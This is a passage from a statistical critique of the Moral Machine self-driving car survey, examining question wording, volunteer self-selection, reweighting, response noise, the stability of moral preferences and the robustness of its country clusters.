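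Answers can also depend on whether people are asked if an action is acceptable or if they would perform it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes several direct comparisons in which people paid more attention to moral norms when judging an action and had a stronger preference for doing nothing when deciding what they would do themselves. The Moral Machine asked what the car should do, which is closer to a judgement. Its small preference for staying on course might have been larger if visitors had imagined themselves driving.

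Giving people more options does not always lead them to avoid a hard choice. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 dilemmas based on film plots and on situations that AI systems might face, and added two options to each, a compromise and a new way of framing the conflict. When people had written the added options, participants chose one of them 60.4% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected from random picks among the four options. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, participants rarely chose either addition.

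### One preference or several?

Awad and colleagues leave open two explanations for the disagreement with Bigman and Gray. The two methods may measure a single, stable set of preferences in different ways, or people's views may be fragmented and inconsistent, so that each method brings out a different part of them.

An experiment on kidney allocation helps separate these possibilities. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed participants 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 60 people had to choose who should receive the kidney. Another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

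When people had to choose, 83.4% of their answers favoured the more popular patient in each pair. Among those who could flip a coin, the figure was 88.7% with undecided answers excluded and 77.3% with them split equally between the patients. To match the forced-choice result, the undecided answers would have to split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient. People who would rather flip a coin therefore seem to have a preference when pressed, but a weaker one than people who are ready to decide. The exact split is uncertain with so few participants, but it shows how a forced choice can record firm convictions and faint leanings in the same way.

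Gender fits this account well. Between 89.5% and 97.9% of people in three differently worded surveys wanted cars to ignore gender. When equal treatment was not an option, most people favoured women. These answers are consistent with each other if people rank equality first and favouring women second, and each question format shows a different part of that ranking. Status and fitness probably work the same way, since large majorities preferred equal treatment in Study 2 and it was the most common answer on the sliders.

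The question format seems to shape people's preferences about age. Support for ignoring age ranged from 41.2% to 77.3%, so a researcher could report a majority on either side by changing how the third option is described. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a person can accept a car that stays on course and still reject one that draws lots between a child and an elderly person. But these numbers don't show a settled public view on age. Preferences about lawfulness may also depend on the format, though only two surveys compared different wordings. The preference for saving more lives held up better across formats, as it was the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first study, on the sliders and in the car experiment with a random draw.

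The Moral Machine therefore provides evidence about whom people would favour if a car had to distinguish between them, but not that they want cars to make such distinctions. On gender, fitness and status, the German commission's ban on distinctions by personal features is closer to public opinion than the site's results suggest. Among personal features, the backlash that Awad and colleagues predicted remains plausible only for age, which between 23% and 59% of people still took into account when they could ignore it.

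## Whether volunteers can stand in for the public

Any backlash over a self-driving car would come from the general public, but the Moral Machine's data come from people who found a website and chose to play. Whether the results apply to other people depends on who the players were and whether their reasons for visiting were related to their answers.

### Who answered

Researchers learned about the visitors from the optional survey, which only about one in five completed. About 70% of respondents were men and 28% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had gone to college. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which describes 463,675 of these respondents, reports that most were under 30 and many were in the neutral middle of the political scale. The most common annual income was under $5,000, so many were probably students.

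Awad and colleagues checked whether survey takers answered the dilemmas differently from visitors in general, and found effects similar in size and direction. It is therefore reasonable to use the survey takers to compare men with women or rich people with poor people. The check doesn't show how people who never visited would answer, because both groups had chosen to visit.

The site was available in ten languages, which also limited who could take part. The dilemmas were pictures, but the instructions and descriptions were text. The site had no Hindi, Bengali or Indonesian version, so visitors from India or Indonesia were probably more comfortable in English than most people in those countries.

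In their supplement, Awad and colleagues offer two defences of the sample. The first is that it covers a broader range of people than most laboratory and online experiments in psychology do. This is true, but psychologists who run such experiments seldom claim to describe world opinion. The second is that the visitors resemble the "population of interest", meaning technology enthusiasts who have thought about self-driving cars and will buy them first. If so, the sample needs no correction, but the team concedes that this population would then have to be only 28% female. This defence might satisfy a carmaker that wants to know its customers, but it is weaker for policy, because self-driving cars can also kill pedestrians who would never buy one.

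### Why 2.3 million people can be worth 23

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains random sampling by comparing it to stirring soup. If the soup is well stirred, a cook can judge it from one spoonful, however large the pot. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) worked out what happens when the sample is not random.

Start with the gap between the average answer of those who took part and the average answer of everyone. It equals the covariance between taking part and the answer, divided by the share of the population that took part. Writing the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations gives:

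**Error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how much they disagree. The term ρ is the correlation between whether a person takes part and what they would answer. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly however the sample came about, as long as people's recorded answers are sincere.

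Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero because chance alone decides who takes part. It also makes ρ smaller as the population grows, which is why a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in the United States as in Luxembourg. With volunteers, nothing keeps ρ small. Using a large survey from before the 2016 election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support, meaning his voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. With that correlation, answers from 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people, are no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

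By coincidence, the Moral Machine also had about 2.3 million visitors. The following illustration borrows Meng's 0.005, since nobody has measured the true figure for the site. It takes the population to be 4 billion internet users and assumes that they divide evenly on some yes-or-no question, which makes σ equal to 0.5. The visitors are then 0.0575% of the population, and the middle term of the formula is 41.7:

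**Error = 0.005 × 41.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10**

The site would show a split of about 60 to 40 where the public is evenly divided. A random sample of *m* people has a typical error of σ/√*m*, which is 0.10 when *m* is about 23. The announcement of a statistics seminar at Stockholm University gives a quicker way to reach the same answer. The number of volunteers needed to match one random respondent is the population size, less one, times the square of the correlation. Here that is 4 billion × 0.000025, or 100,000, so 2.3 million volunteers match 23 random respondents.

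When the two kinds of character always face each other, an AMCE equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share, so an error of 10 percentage points in the share would move the AMCE by about 0.2. The published confidence interval for age is only about 0.003 wide. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, attributes the problem to error bars that count only sampling error. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", because the interval shrinks around the wrong number as a biased sample grows.

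### How lopsided would the visitors have to be?

The figure of 23 depends heavily on the borrowed correlation of 0.005, which implies different amounts of selection in the two examples. In Meng's election survey, it means that other voters were about 10% more likely than Trump's voters to report their choice. The Moral Machine sampled a much smaller share of its population, so the same correlation requires stronger selection. People on one side of the question would have to be about 50% more likely to visit than people on the other. If they were 10% more likely, the error would be about 2.5 percentage points and the sample would again be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, however many internet users there are.

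Relative visiting rates are easier to judge than correlations. Suppose that the public divides evenly on each preference below and that everyone always answers the same way. The last column shows how much likelier one side must have been to visit to produce the split on the site:

| Preference | Split on the site | Visiting rate of supporters compared with opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing the young | 74.5 to 25.5 | 2.9 times |
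| Sparing women | 56 to 44 | 1.3 times |
| Staying on course | 53 to 47 | 1.1 times |

If men and women are equally common among internet users, men were about two and a half times as likely as women to end up in the survey. Self-selection can clearly produce differences of that size, but this one has an obvious explanation, since a website about cars and artificial intelligence appeals to more men than women. It is hard to think of a reason why people who would save a child should be three times as likely to visit as people who would save a pensioner. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to have created the preference for the young, although it could have made it look considerably stronger or weaker. The preferences for women and for staying on course are much less secure, because a modest imbalance would be enough to produce them.

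### Reweighting the American visitors

Awad and colleagues tried to correct for the imbalance in one country, the United States. They used post-stratification, which reweights respondents so that their mix of characteristics matches a known population. They took the population data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012 to 2016, which has about 15 million records.

The team divided Americans into 300 cells by age (six levels), sex (two), income (five) and education (five). One cell might contain women in a certain age group with a bachelor's degree and an income between $25,001 and $50,000. Each visitor's weight is their cell's share of the census data divided by its share of the Moral Machine data. A visitor from a group that makes up 2% of Americans but only 0.5% of the American visitors would get a weight of four, and if young male graduates were three times as common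 on the site as in the country, each would get a weight of one third.

Visitors who had taken the survey fell into 280 of the 300 cells. The team dropped the other 20 cells, which hold less than 4% of the census population, because they had no visitors to reweight. It also left out people younger than 15 or older than 75 and those with vocational training.

According to Awad and colleagues, eight of the nine effects kept both their direction and their order. The exception was the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was the second weakest effect worldwide. The five strongest effects changed only slightly in size.

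This rules out the explanation that the American results merely reflect too many young men. But the study's other results already made a large change unlikely. Men were about 6 percentage points less likely than women to spare the female characters, so raising women's share of a sample from 30% to 50% adds only about one point to the share of choices that spare women. No demographic effect was larger than 0.1, so even drastic reweighting could hardly change the averages. For the same reason, weights based on these characteristics can't remove much bias if the bias comes from something else.

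Visitors may also differ from the public in religion and politics, which the census data do not cover. An increase of one standard deviation in religiosity was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in visitors' tendency to spare humans over pets. If the American visitors were half a standard deviation less religious than the American public (an invented figure), the site would understate the share of choices for humans by about 4.5 points. The census weights would correct this only to the extent that religiosity is related to age, sex, income and education.

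Post-stratification also assumes that people who visited the site resemble people in the same cell who did not. For example, a retired woman without a degree who chose to judge self-driving cars has to represent similar women who never would, and her answers carry more weight when there are fewer visitors like her. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They also note that comparing countries would require post-stratification in each of the other 129, which they did not attempt because suitable population data were hard to obtain. The American check therefore does not show how much visitors from Egypt or Vietnam differ from their compatriots, and the difference could be larger where fewer people use the internet or read one of the site's languages.

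### Whose average is the global average?

The headline figures pool all decisions, so a country counts in proportion to its traffic. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France were among those with the most visitors. Awad and colleagues discuss two alternatives, weighting all countries equally and weighting them by population. An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the three can be:

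| | Share of visitors | Share of population | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Country B | 25% | 79% | 0.3 |
| Country C | 5% | 1% | 0.7 |

The same data give an average effect of 0.46 when weighted by visitors, 0.50 when countries are weighted equally, and 0.34 when weighted by population. All three averages are correct, but they describe the typical visitor, the typical country and the typical person, respectively.

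Weighting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as India, and one visitor from the smallest national sample in the study would count as much as about 4,400 from the largest. Weighting by population lets a few very large countries dominate. It also relies most on the assumption that visitors resemble their compatriots, because each visitor from a populous country with little traffic represents a very large number of people. Weighting by number of visitors avoids these problems, but the results then depend on where the site happened to go viral. Awad and colleagues consider all three methods justifiable and open to criticism, and they weighted by visitors for the main results.

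For a claim about what humanity prefers, population weights are the natural choice and visitor weights are the hardest to defend. In the charts that Awad and colleagues provide, most countries' effects for age lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. An average can't fall outside the range of the values being averaged, so no weighting scheme would make that preference disappear. The effects for social status vary more, from about 0.2 to 0.5, and those for gender run from around zero to 0.3. Status could therefore rank above legality or below fitness depending on the weights, and the size of the preference for women depends a good deal on which countries get the most weight.

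### The same preferences in other samples

Weighting can change only how much each volunteer's answers count, so a better test is to put similar dilemmas to people selected by researchers. Bigman and Gray did this with quasi-representative American and British samples. In forced choices, the participants' gender preference was in the same direction as in the Moral Machine data but differed in size.

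Frank and colleagues designed seven studies to replicate the Moral Machine in the United States and Denmark, with more than 12,000 decisions in total. Six ran online and the last was a large laboratory experiment. In their simplest dilemma, one passenger against one pedestrian, between two thirds and four fifths of the American participants spared the pedestrian. Moral Machine visitors also preferred pedestrians, but less strongly, sparing them in about 53% to 56% of the relevant dilemmas. Part of the gap must come from the design, since visitors to the site could also base their choice on who the characters were.

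For *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) collected 12,815 choices from a nationally representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden. In their scenario, a rock falls onto the road in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues, it hits the rock and its passengers die. If it swerves, it kills pedestrians crossing the other lane. Each participant judged ten versions, with one to five people in the car and one to five on the road.

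The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group judged dilemmas with adult pedestrians who had done nothing wrong, one had jaywalking adults, and one had children who were crossing properly. The passengers were always adults. The last column of the table shows how many passengers had to be in the car before the average respondent was prepared to kill a single pedestrian to save them:

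| Pedestrians | Spared in | Odds of being spared | Passengers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blameless adults | 78% of choices | 3.5 to 1 | about 4 |
| Jaywalking adults | 61% | 1.6 to 1 | more than 2 |
| Blameless children | 89% | 8.1 to 1 | 6 |

Three of the Moral Machine's preferences kept their direction here: those for pedestrians, the young and people who obey the law. Age and legality had about equally strong effects. Being a child multiplied a pedestrian's odds of survival by about 2.3, and jaywalking divided them by about the same factor. Legality also came just behind age on the Moral Machine.

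The preference for saving more lives held up less well. It was the second strongest on the Moral Machine, and when the groups differed in size, most of the Swedish choices did save the larger one. But the average respondent would have let three passengers die rather than kill one blameless pedestrian, and only 20% of respondents saved the greater number every time they could. A possible explanation comes from the statistical model of Habla and colleagues. In the group with blameless adults, each additional passenger counted about as much as each additional pedestrian, but killing any pedestrian at all carried a large fixed penalty.

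The Swedish result does not clearly contradict the Moral Machine, because the Swedish scenario combines two attributes that the Moral Machine varied separately. Staying on course always saved the pedestrians, so the fixed penalty could reflect a reluctance to swerve, a special concern for pedestrians, or both. Both preferences were weak in the Moral Machine. In the Swedish scenario, the passengers were also already going to hit the rock, while the pedestrians were bystanders. Many people may object more to endangering a bystander than to choosing between two groups already endangered by failed brakes. Either way, a strong average preference for saving more lives does not mean that the public will accept every sacrifice that reduces the death toll.

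These samples come from North America and Western Europe, where the Moral Machine also had much of its traffic. Surveys from Asia have tended to ask different questions. Morita and Managi, in *Causes of Social Dilemma*, gathered 14,829 responses from across Japan about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers. They found the same conflict as in the United States between the car people consider moral and the car they want for themselves. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked about four general strategies for programming a car in a survey of 460 people in China, whose views on how to design a car differed markedly from their views on which to buy. Neither survey varied the characters as the Moral Machine did, so neither can show whether the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for sparing the young exists among people who never visited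 the site.

The trolley dataset has firmer support outside the West. Before it appeared, a survey of random samples of 1,000 people in China, Russia and the United States had found that more people accept the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop. This is the smaller of the two gaps in the ranking of the three dilemmas, so it is the one a biased sample could most easily have produced by accident.

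## Whether people give the same answer twice

A visitor to the Moral Machine who saves a child on Monday might save the pensioner in the same dilemma on Tuesday, with no change in their values. This variation is called response noise, and even a perfectly representative sample would not remove it. Recruiting more people reduces random sampling error but not the distortion from noise, because the new visitors' answers are just as noisy.

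### What the site's own checks can't show

The obvious way to measure noise in people's answers is to ask the same question again, but the site drew on about 26 million dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw one twice. The sliders don't provide a second, independent answer, because their starting positions depended on the visitor's choices.

Awad and colleagues found similar effects at all 13 positions in a session, which shows that the averages are stable but not that individuals answer consistently. If every visitor had an independent 74.5% chance of sparing the young each time, two answers to the same dilemma would match only 62% of the time. If 74.5% of visitors always spared the young and the rest never did, repeated answers would always match. The AMCE would be equally stable in both cases.

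The dataset probably contains some accidental repeats. When each side has one character, only six pairs test age, which makes 108 dilemmas across the 18 situations. If the site chose group sizes and situations evenly and did not block repeats, about one session in 2,700 would contain the same one-against-one age dilemma twice. That would be about a thousand sessions in the whole dataset, enough for a rough estimate of noise in these dilemmas but not in others.

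### What noise does to an effect

Suppose each person has a definite preference in a dilemma but reports the opposite with probability *t*. If a share *p* of people prefer to save the young, those who choose the young are the people who prefer them and report it correctly, plus the people who prefer the older group and report the opposite:

**Measured share = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)t**

Since the AMCE for age is twice the share minus 1, this gives:

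**Measured AMCE = (1 − 2t) × true AMCE**

When most people favour the young, random errors move the result towards an even split, because more people can mistakenly choose the old than the young.

Two answers to the same question agree if both are correct or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability:

**Agreement = (1 − t)² + t²**

An agreement rate of 75% implies that *t* is 14.6%, which makes the factor 1 − 2*t* about 0.71. A measured AMCE of 0.49 would then be 0.49 / 0.71, or about 0.69, without noise. In terms of choices, the share sparing the young would rise from 74.5% to about 85%. Other agreement rates give these results:

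| Agreement between two answers | Error rate *t* | Factor 1 − 2*t* | A measured 0.49 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 5.3% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 11.3% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 14.6% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 62% | 25.5% | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Noise of this kind can't change the direction of an effect as long as *t* is below 50%. It can change the ranking of the nine attributes only if *t* differs between them. For example, true effects of 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.42 and 0.45 when *t* is 15% for the first and 5% for the second.

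The larger effects among visitors who opened the written descriptions fit this account, since misreading a picture is one source of noise.

### How often people agree with themselves

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured this noise in political science. They repeated eight published conjoint studies, on subjects such as immigrants, election candidates and housing developments, with 3,289 American respondents. Each respondent made five choices and then repeated the first one with the left and right options swapped. Compared with the 50% expected from random choice, respondents picked the same option both times in 77% of cases on average, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across the studies.

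The average effects were much more stable than individuals' answers. When the team compared its 170 average marginal component effects (AMCEs) with the published ones, the median correlation within a study was 0.9. Replicating an average effect is therefore not evidence that individuals answer consistently. It also doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the original and replicated estimates can both be too small by the same factor.

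To correct an AMCE, Clayton and colleagues estimate *t* from the agreement rate and divide the AMCE by 1 − 2*t*. For existing data without repeated questions, they compare pairs of different questions that the same person answered. The answers match more often when the questions differ in fewer attributes, so they fit a line to the match rates and extend it to zero differences. In all eight studies, the resulting estimate was close to the agreement rate they had measured directly. Researchers could try this method on the Moral Machine data, although the characters vary between dilemmas, which makes it harder to count how many features two dilemmas share.

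The correction can shrink or reverse differences between groups, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found lower agreement among younger, male and non-white respondents. If men and women had the same true AMCE of 0.5 but error rates of 15% and 10%, the measured effects would be 0.35 and 0.40, and the difference would come entirely from error. Across the eight studies, correction increased about 82% of the differences between groups, reduced about 12% and reversed about 5%. In one immigration study, a gap of 4 percentage points between men and women almost disappeared after correction.

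Noise doesn't undermine the Moral Machine's main claim about individuals, because it can't reverse a group's preference. It is also unlikely to explain why men spared female characters about 6 percentage points less often than women did. The overall preference for women is small, so noise can't shrink it by much. Even if women never made an error, men would have to report the opposite of their preference about 29% of the time to produce that gap. Noise could more plausibly explain why countries differ in the strength of a large preference, such as the one for the young.

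### Does one correction fit every dilemma?

Dividing every effect by the same number assumes that errors are about equally common for all options. Clayton and colleagues tested this with 48 pairs of hypothetical news articles, asking about 50 people to judge each pair twice and then repeating the experiment with about 100 per pair. They found no systematic differences between pairs in how often people gave the same answer twice. But with 50 people, the margin of error for one pair is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

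The Moral Machine's data suggest a limit on the error rate, *t*, because the measured share choosing an option can't exceed 1 − *t* even if everyone prefers it. Agrawal and colleagues found that 88% of visitors spared a boy, who was crossing on green in the car's path, rather than an elderly man, so at most 12% of answers to that dilemma can have been errors. If the error rate were 12% in all age dilemmas, the corrected AMCE would be about 0.64, somewhat below the 0.69 in the example. Error rates may be higher in less one-sided dilemmas, in which case no single correction factor is right for all of them.

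A deeper problem is that the correction assumes everyone has a preference to report. R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to software for the method, says that correction "reveals true preferences". Suppose that 49% of visitors always spare the young and the other 51% have no preference and choose at random. The measured AMCE is 0.49 and repeated answers agree 74.5% of the time, so the correction raises the effect to 0.70. But the original 0.49 already described the population correctly, so there was no error to remove. The coin-flippers in the earlier kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people without a preference are common in moral surveys.

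### The same kidney patients, session after session

In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney. They invited participants to up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices. Six of these choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis excludes people who answered fewer than half of the questions, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

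The team measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so the minimum is 50%. In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated choices. On one of the three hard choices, they did so 85.8% of the time. That choice was between a patient who would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years, and another who would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven. The second patient was also heavier but would be able to work more hours. Results for the other two hard choices were similar.

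These percentages look better than those from the political surveys, but they measure how often people gave their usual answer, while the surveys measured how often two answers from the same person matched. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will give matching answers to two randomly chosen repetitions only about 68% of the time. Allowing for the spread between people, the averages for the hard choices imply that two answers from the same person matched roughly 80% of the time, only slightly above the average that Clayton and colleagues found.

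Careless clicking explains little of this instability. Participants in the second study had to confirm each decision and could go back, but they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one hard choice, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 for usual ones. Answers varied most when a person's other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally, which suggests that much of the instability comes from close decisions.

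Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person would choose the same patient. In the second study, they agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. However, a model based on 60 answers is imprecise. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the models agreed only 88.6% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions would have appeared even if that person had been perfectly consistent.

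The researchers took the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. The gap is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the artificial answers contained no noise. A person with constant priorities who gave varying answers to close calls would also produce models that agreed less than 88.6% of the time.

### Noise or a change of mind?

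If people change their answer because they have reconsidered, a policymaker should probably follow the later one, but if they are wavering, neither answer deserves more weight.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, used the time between sessions to look for real change. Pure noise should cause as much disagreement after two days as after a week, whereas real change should build up. The study analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six choices appeared twice in every session, and people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The models fitted to a person's sessions agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Some priorities apparently drifted, although time accounted for little of the instability.

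The drift also affected predictions. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later answers. Among the 153 people least stable on both of the study's measures, errors became more frequent as the test questions got further from the training session. This held for three of the four training sessions, and the trend was smaller for everyone else. When training and test answers came from the same mix of sessions, models of these 153 people still had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the 147 most stable people. Either unstable values or noisy answers to the test questions could cause that gap.

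The more stable participants relied on fewer features of the patients over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features in 60 pairs of patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, mostly in Britain, the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Each dilemma involved sacrificing one person to save five, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person facing the choice should go ahead. On average, 49% of ratings changed, but only 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. In the Footbridge dilemma, which also appears in the trolley dataset, 10% crossed the midpoint.

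The same people were invited back after another week, and the final analysis included 241 of them. People who had changed a judgement between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again, whereas a reasoned change of mind ought to last. Only 16.2% said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind. Even if all their changes were reasoned, those made up less than a fifth of the changes in the data. People who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were not clearly more likely to change their answers.

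A separate survey by Clayton and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It repeated conjoint questions about election candidates after roughly a week and found 79.5% agreement, no lower than the typical rate for questions repeated within minutes. If people mostly changed their minds over days, the longer gap should have reduced agreement, though the comparison is rough because the surveys differed in content. Most inconsistency over a week or two looks like wavering. None of these studies shows what happens over years.

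Some AI developers handle inconsistent answers by discarding weak preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. Slight preferences were too inconsistent, so the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where someone had rated one response "much better". This is reasonable for chatbot responses but works less well for moral trade-offs because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls are the most informative about the point at which a person's choice changes. A survey that kept only firm answers would show that people save a child rather than a dog, but not how many extra years of life for one kidney patient outweigh a longer wait for another.

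## How stable the three country clusters are

Awad and colleagues called their division of 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters "fairly robust". They also argued that the clusters roughly matched known cultural regions, which was a reason to trust the volunteers' answers.

Hierarchical clustering finds groups in any data, so finding three clusters doesn't prove that a new sample of visitors would produce the same ones. The method would build a tree even from 130 rows of random numbers, and cutting that tree near the top would produce three groups.

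### From nine effects to three clusters

The team calculated the nine AMCEs for each country and converted them to z-scores:

**z = (country's effect − average of all countries) / standard deviation between countries**

A z-score of 1 for age means that a country's preference for the young is one standard deviation stronger than average. Without z-scores, the attributes on which countries differ most would dominate the result.

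However, converting the effects to z-scores also magnifies small differences between countries. In Awad and colleagues' charts, the effect of staying on course ranges from about 0 to 0.09 and the effect of sparing humans over pets from about 0.3 to 0.7. This means that, depending on the country, visitors stayed on course in about 50% to 54.5% of dilemmas and spared the humans in about 65% to 85%. After the conversion, both attributes have the same standard deviation. If, for example, the original standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.08, a gap of 0.04 between two countries would become 2 units for staying on course but only half a unit for sparing humans over pets. If much of the small variation in staying on course is sampling error, the conversion magnifies that error.

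The next step calculates the Euclidean distance between each pair of countries from their z-scores on the nine attributes. All nine have equal weight, even though some overlap. Countries that strongly prefer to save the young also tend to strongly prefer saving more lives, with a correlation of 0.65, so a cultural difference that affects both preferences counts nearly twice.

Clustering starts with every country in its own group, which gives 8,385 pairs to compare. At each step, a rule called Ward linkage merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. For groups of *n* and *m* countries whose centres are a distance *d* apart, the cost of merging is:

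**Cost = n × m / (n + m) × d²**

Merging two single countries 2 units apart increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 2, while merging two groups of 20 countries with centres 1 unit apart increases it by 10. The rule therefore tends to merge single countries early and large groups late. After 127 mergers, three groups remain.

Ward linkage never undoes a merger, so if an inaccurate estimate places a small country next to the wrong neighbour, the two stay together. But the procedure involves no chance, so anyone who runs it on the same numbers gets the same tree. K-means, a common alternative, usually starts from randomly chosen centres. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a paper on how context affects moral judgments, gives an example where K-means grouped the same scenarios differently after a different random start. Ward linkage avoids this problem, but getting the same tree from the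 same numbers doesn't show that a new sample of visitors would produce it.

### How Ward linkage performed against the alternatives

In their supplement, Awad and colleagues compare Ward linkage with average linkage, complete linkage and K-means. Average linkage merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, while complete linkage instead compares groups by the distance between their two furthest members. K-means fixes the number of groups in advance and moves countries between them to reduce the variation within each group.

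The team used two indices to judge the results. The Calinski-Harabasz index is high when the groups' centres are far apart and the countries within each group are close together. The silhouette index starts with each country's average distance to the rest of its own group, *a*, and to the nearest other group, *b*:

**Silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)**

A country with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4 scores 0.25. A score near zero means the country lies on the border between clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The index averages these scores over all countries.

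On the Calinski-Harabasz index, Ward linkage scored better than the other two linkage rules for fewer than 20 groups, but K-means scored better still. On the silhouette index, average linkage was best for fewer than ten groups, and Ward linkage was best only for larger numbers. Ward linkage was therefore not the best method on either index for the three clusters in the published conclusion.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because k-means directly minimizes the variation that the Calinski-Harabasz index penalizes, which gives it a built-in advantage on that index. Average linkage often splits off a few unusual cases and leaves nearly everything else in one large group, which can produce a good silhouette score without being informative. Hierarchical clustering was also a sensible choice because the researchers wanted to see smaller groups nested within larger ones.

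A bigger limitation is that neither index measures stability. Both are calculated as if the 130 sets of effects were exact, whether a set comes from 101 people or 448,125. Awad and colleagues also don't use the indices to justify choosing three clusters. They simply describe the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters as the three major branches at the top of the tree.

Two further checks offered as evidence that the clusters are valid add little support, because both reuse the nine effects that produced the clusters. The first found that countries in the same cluster have more similar patterns of effects, and the second found that the three clusters occupy different parts of a two-dimensional map of the countries. A procedure that groups similar countries together will almost always produce clusters that pass both checks.

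### The comparison with a cultural map

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, based on international surveys of people's values, is a more independent check. Awad and colleagues used a version with nine cultural groups: Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, English-speaking, Baltic, Latin American, Islamic, Confucian and South Asian. They cut their own tree into nine clusters instead of three to compare it with the map.

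They calculated two measures of agreement between the clusters and the cultural groups. Purity is the share of countries that belong to the most common cultural group in their cluster, and the same group can be the most common in several clusters. Maximum matching is stricter because it pairs each cluster with a different cultural group, using the pairing that correctly places the most countries.

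Purity was 0.5888 (63 of 107 countries) and maximum matching was 0.5421 (58 of 107). The team left out countries that the map doesn't classify. The purity score means that about four in ten countries belong to a different cultural group from the one that dominates their cluster. One of the best matches is a cluster of 19 countries, 16 of them from Latin America. Those 16 make up about a quarter of the 63.

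The researchers then assigned countries to nine clusters at random 1,000 times. The random clusters matched the map much less well, and the researchers concluded that their own clusters were robust. But almost any pattern that makes neighbouring countries resemble each other would match the map better than random assignment does. If there are nine equally common cultural groups and a cluster has 12 countries drawn at random, its most common group will have about three members, for a purity of about 0.27.

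Comparing the Moral Machine clusters with random assignment can only rule out the possibility that the answers have nothing to do with culture, geography or anything related to them, and the published scores rule that out convincingly. A harder benchmark would group countries by continent or main language and check whether the Moral Machine clusters match the cultural map more closely than those groups do.

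These results provide much less support for the division into three clusters. Going from nine clusters to three takes six more mergers, and the comparison with the map tests none of them. The Eastern cluster, for example, combines Confucian and Islamic countries, which the map keeps apart. Purity would also be a poor test of the three clusters, because they can match at most three of the map's nine groups.

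### Which countries ended up together

The full list of nine clusters contains some familiar regions and some unexpected members:

| Broad cluster | Familiar members | Less expected members |
|---|---|---|
| Western | United States, Canada, United Kingdom, Ireland | Vietnam, Tunisia, Lithuania |
| Western | Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland | Brazil |
| Eastern | China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait |
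| Eastern | India, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt | Armenia, Macedonia |
| Southern | France, Réunion, New Caledonia | Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Mongolia |
| Southern | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico | Turkey, Azerbaijan, Philippines |

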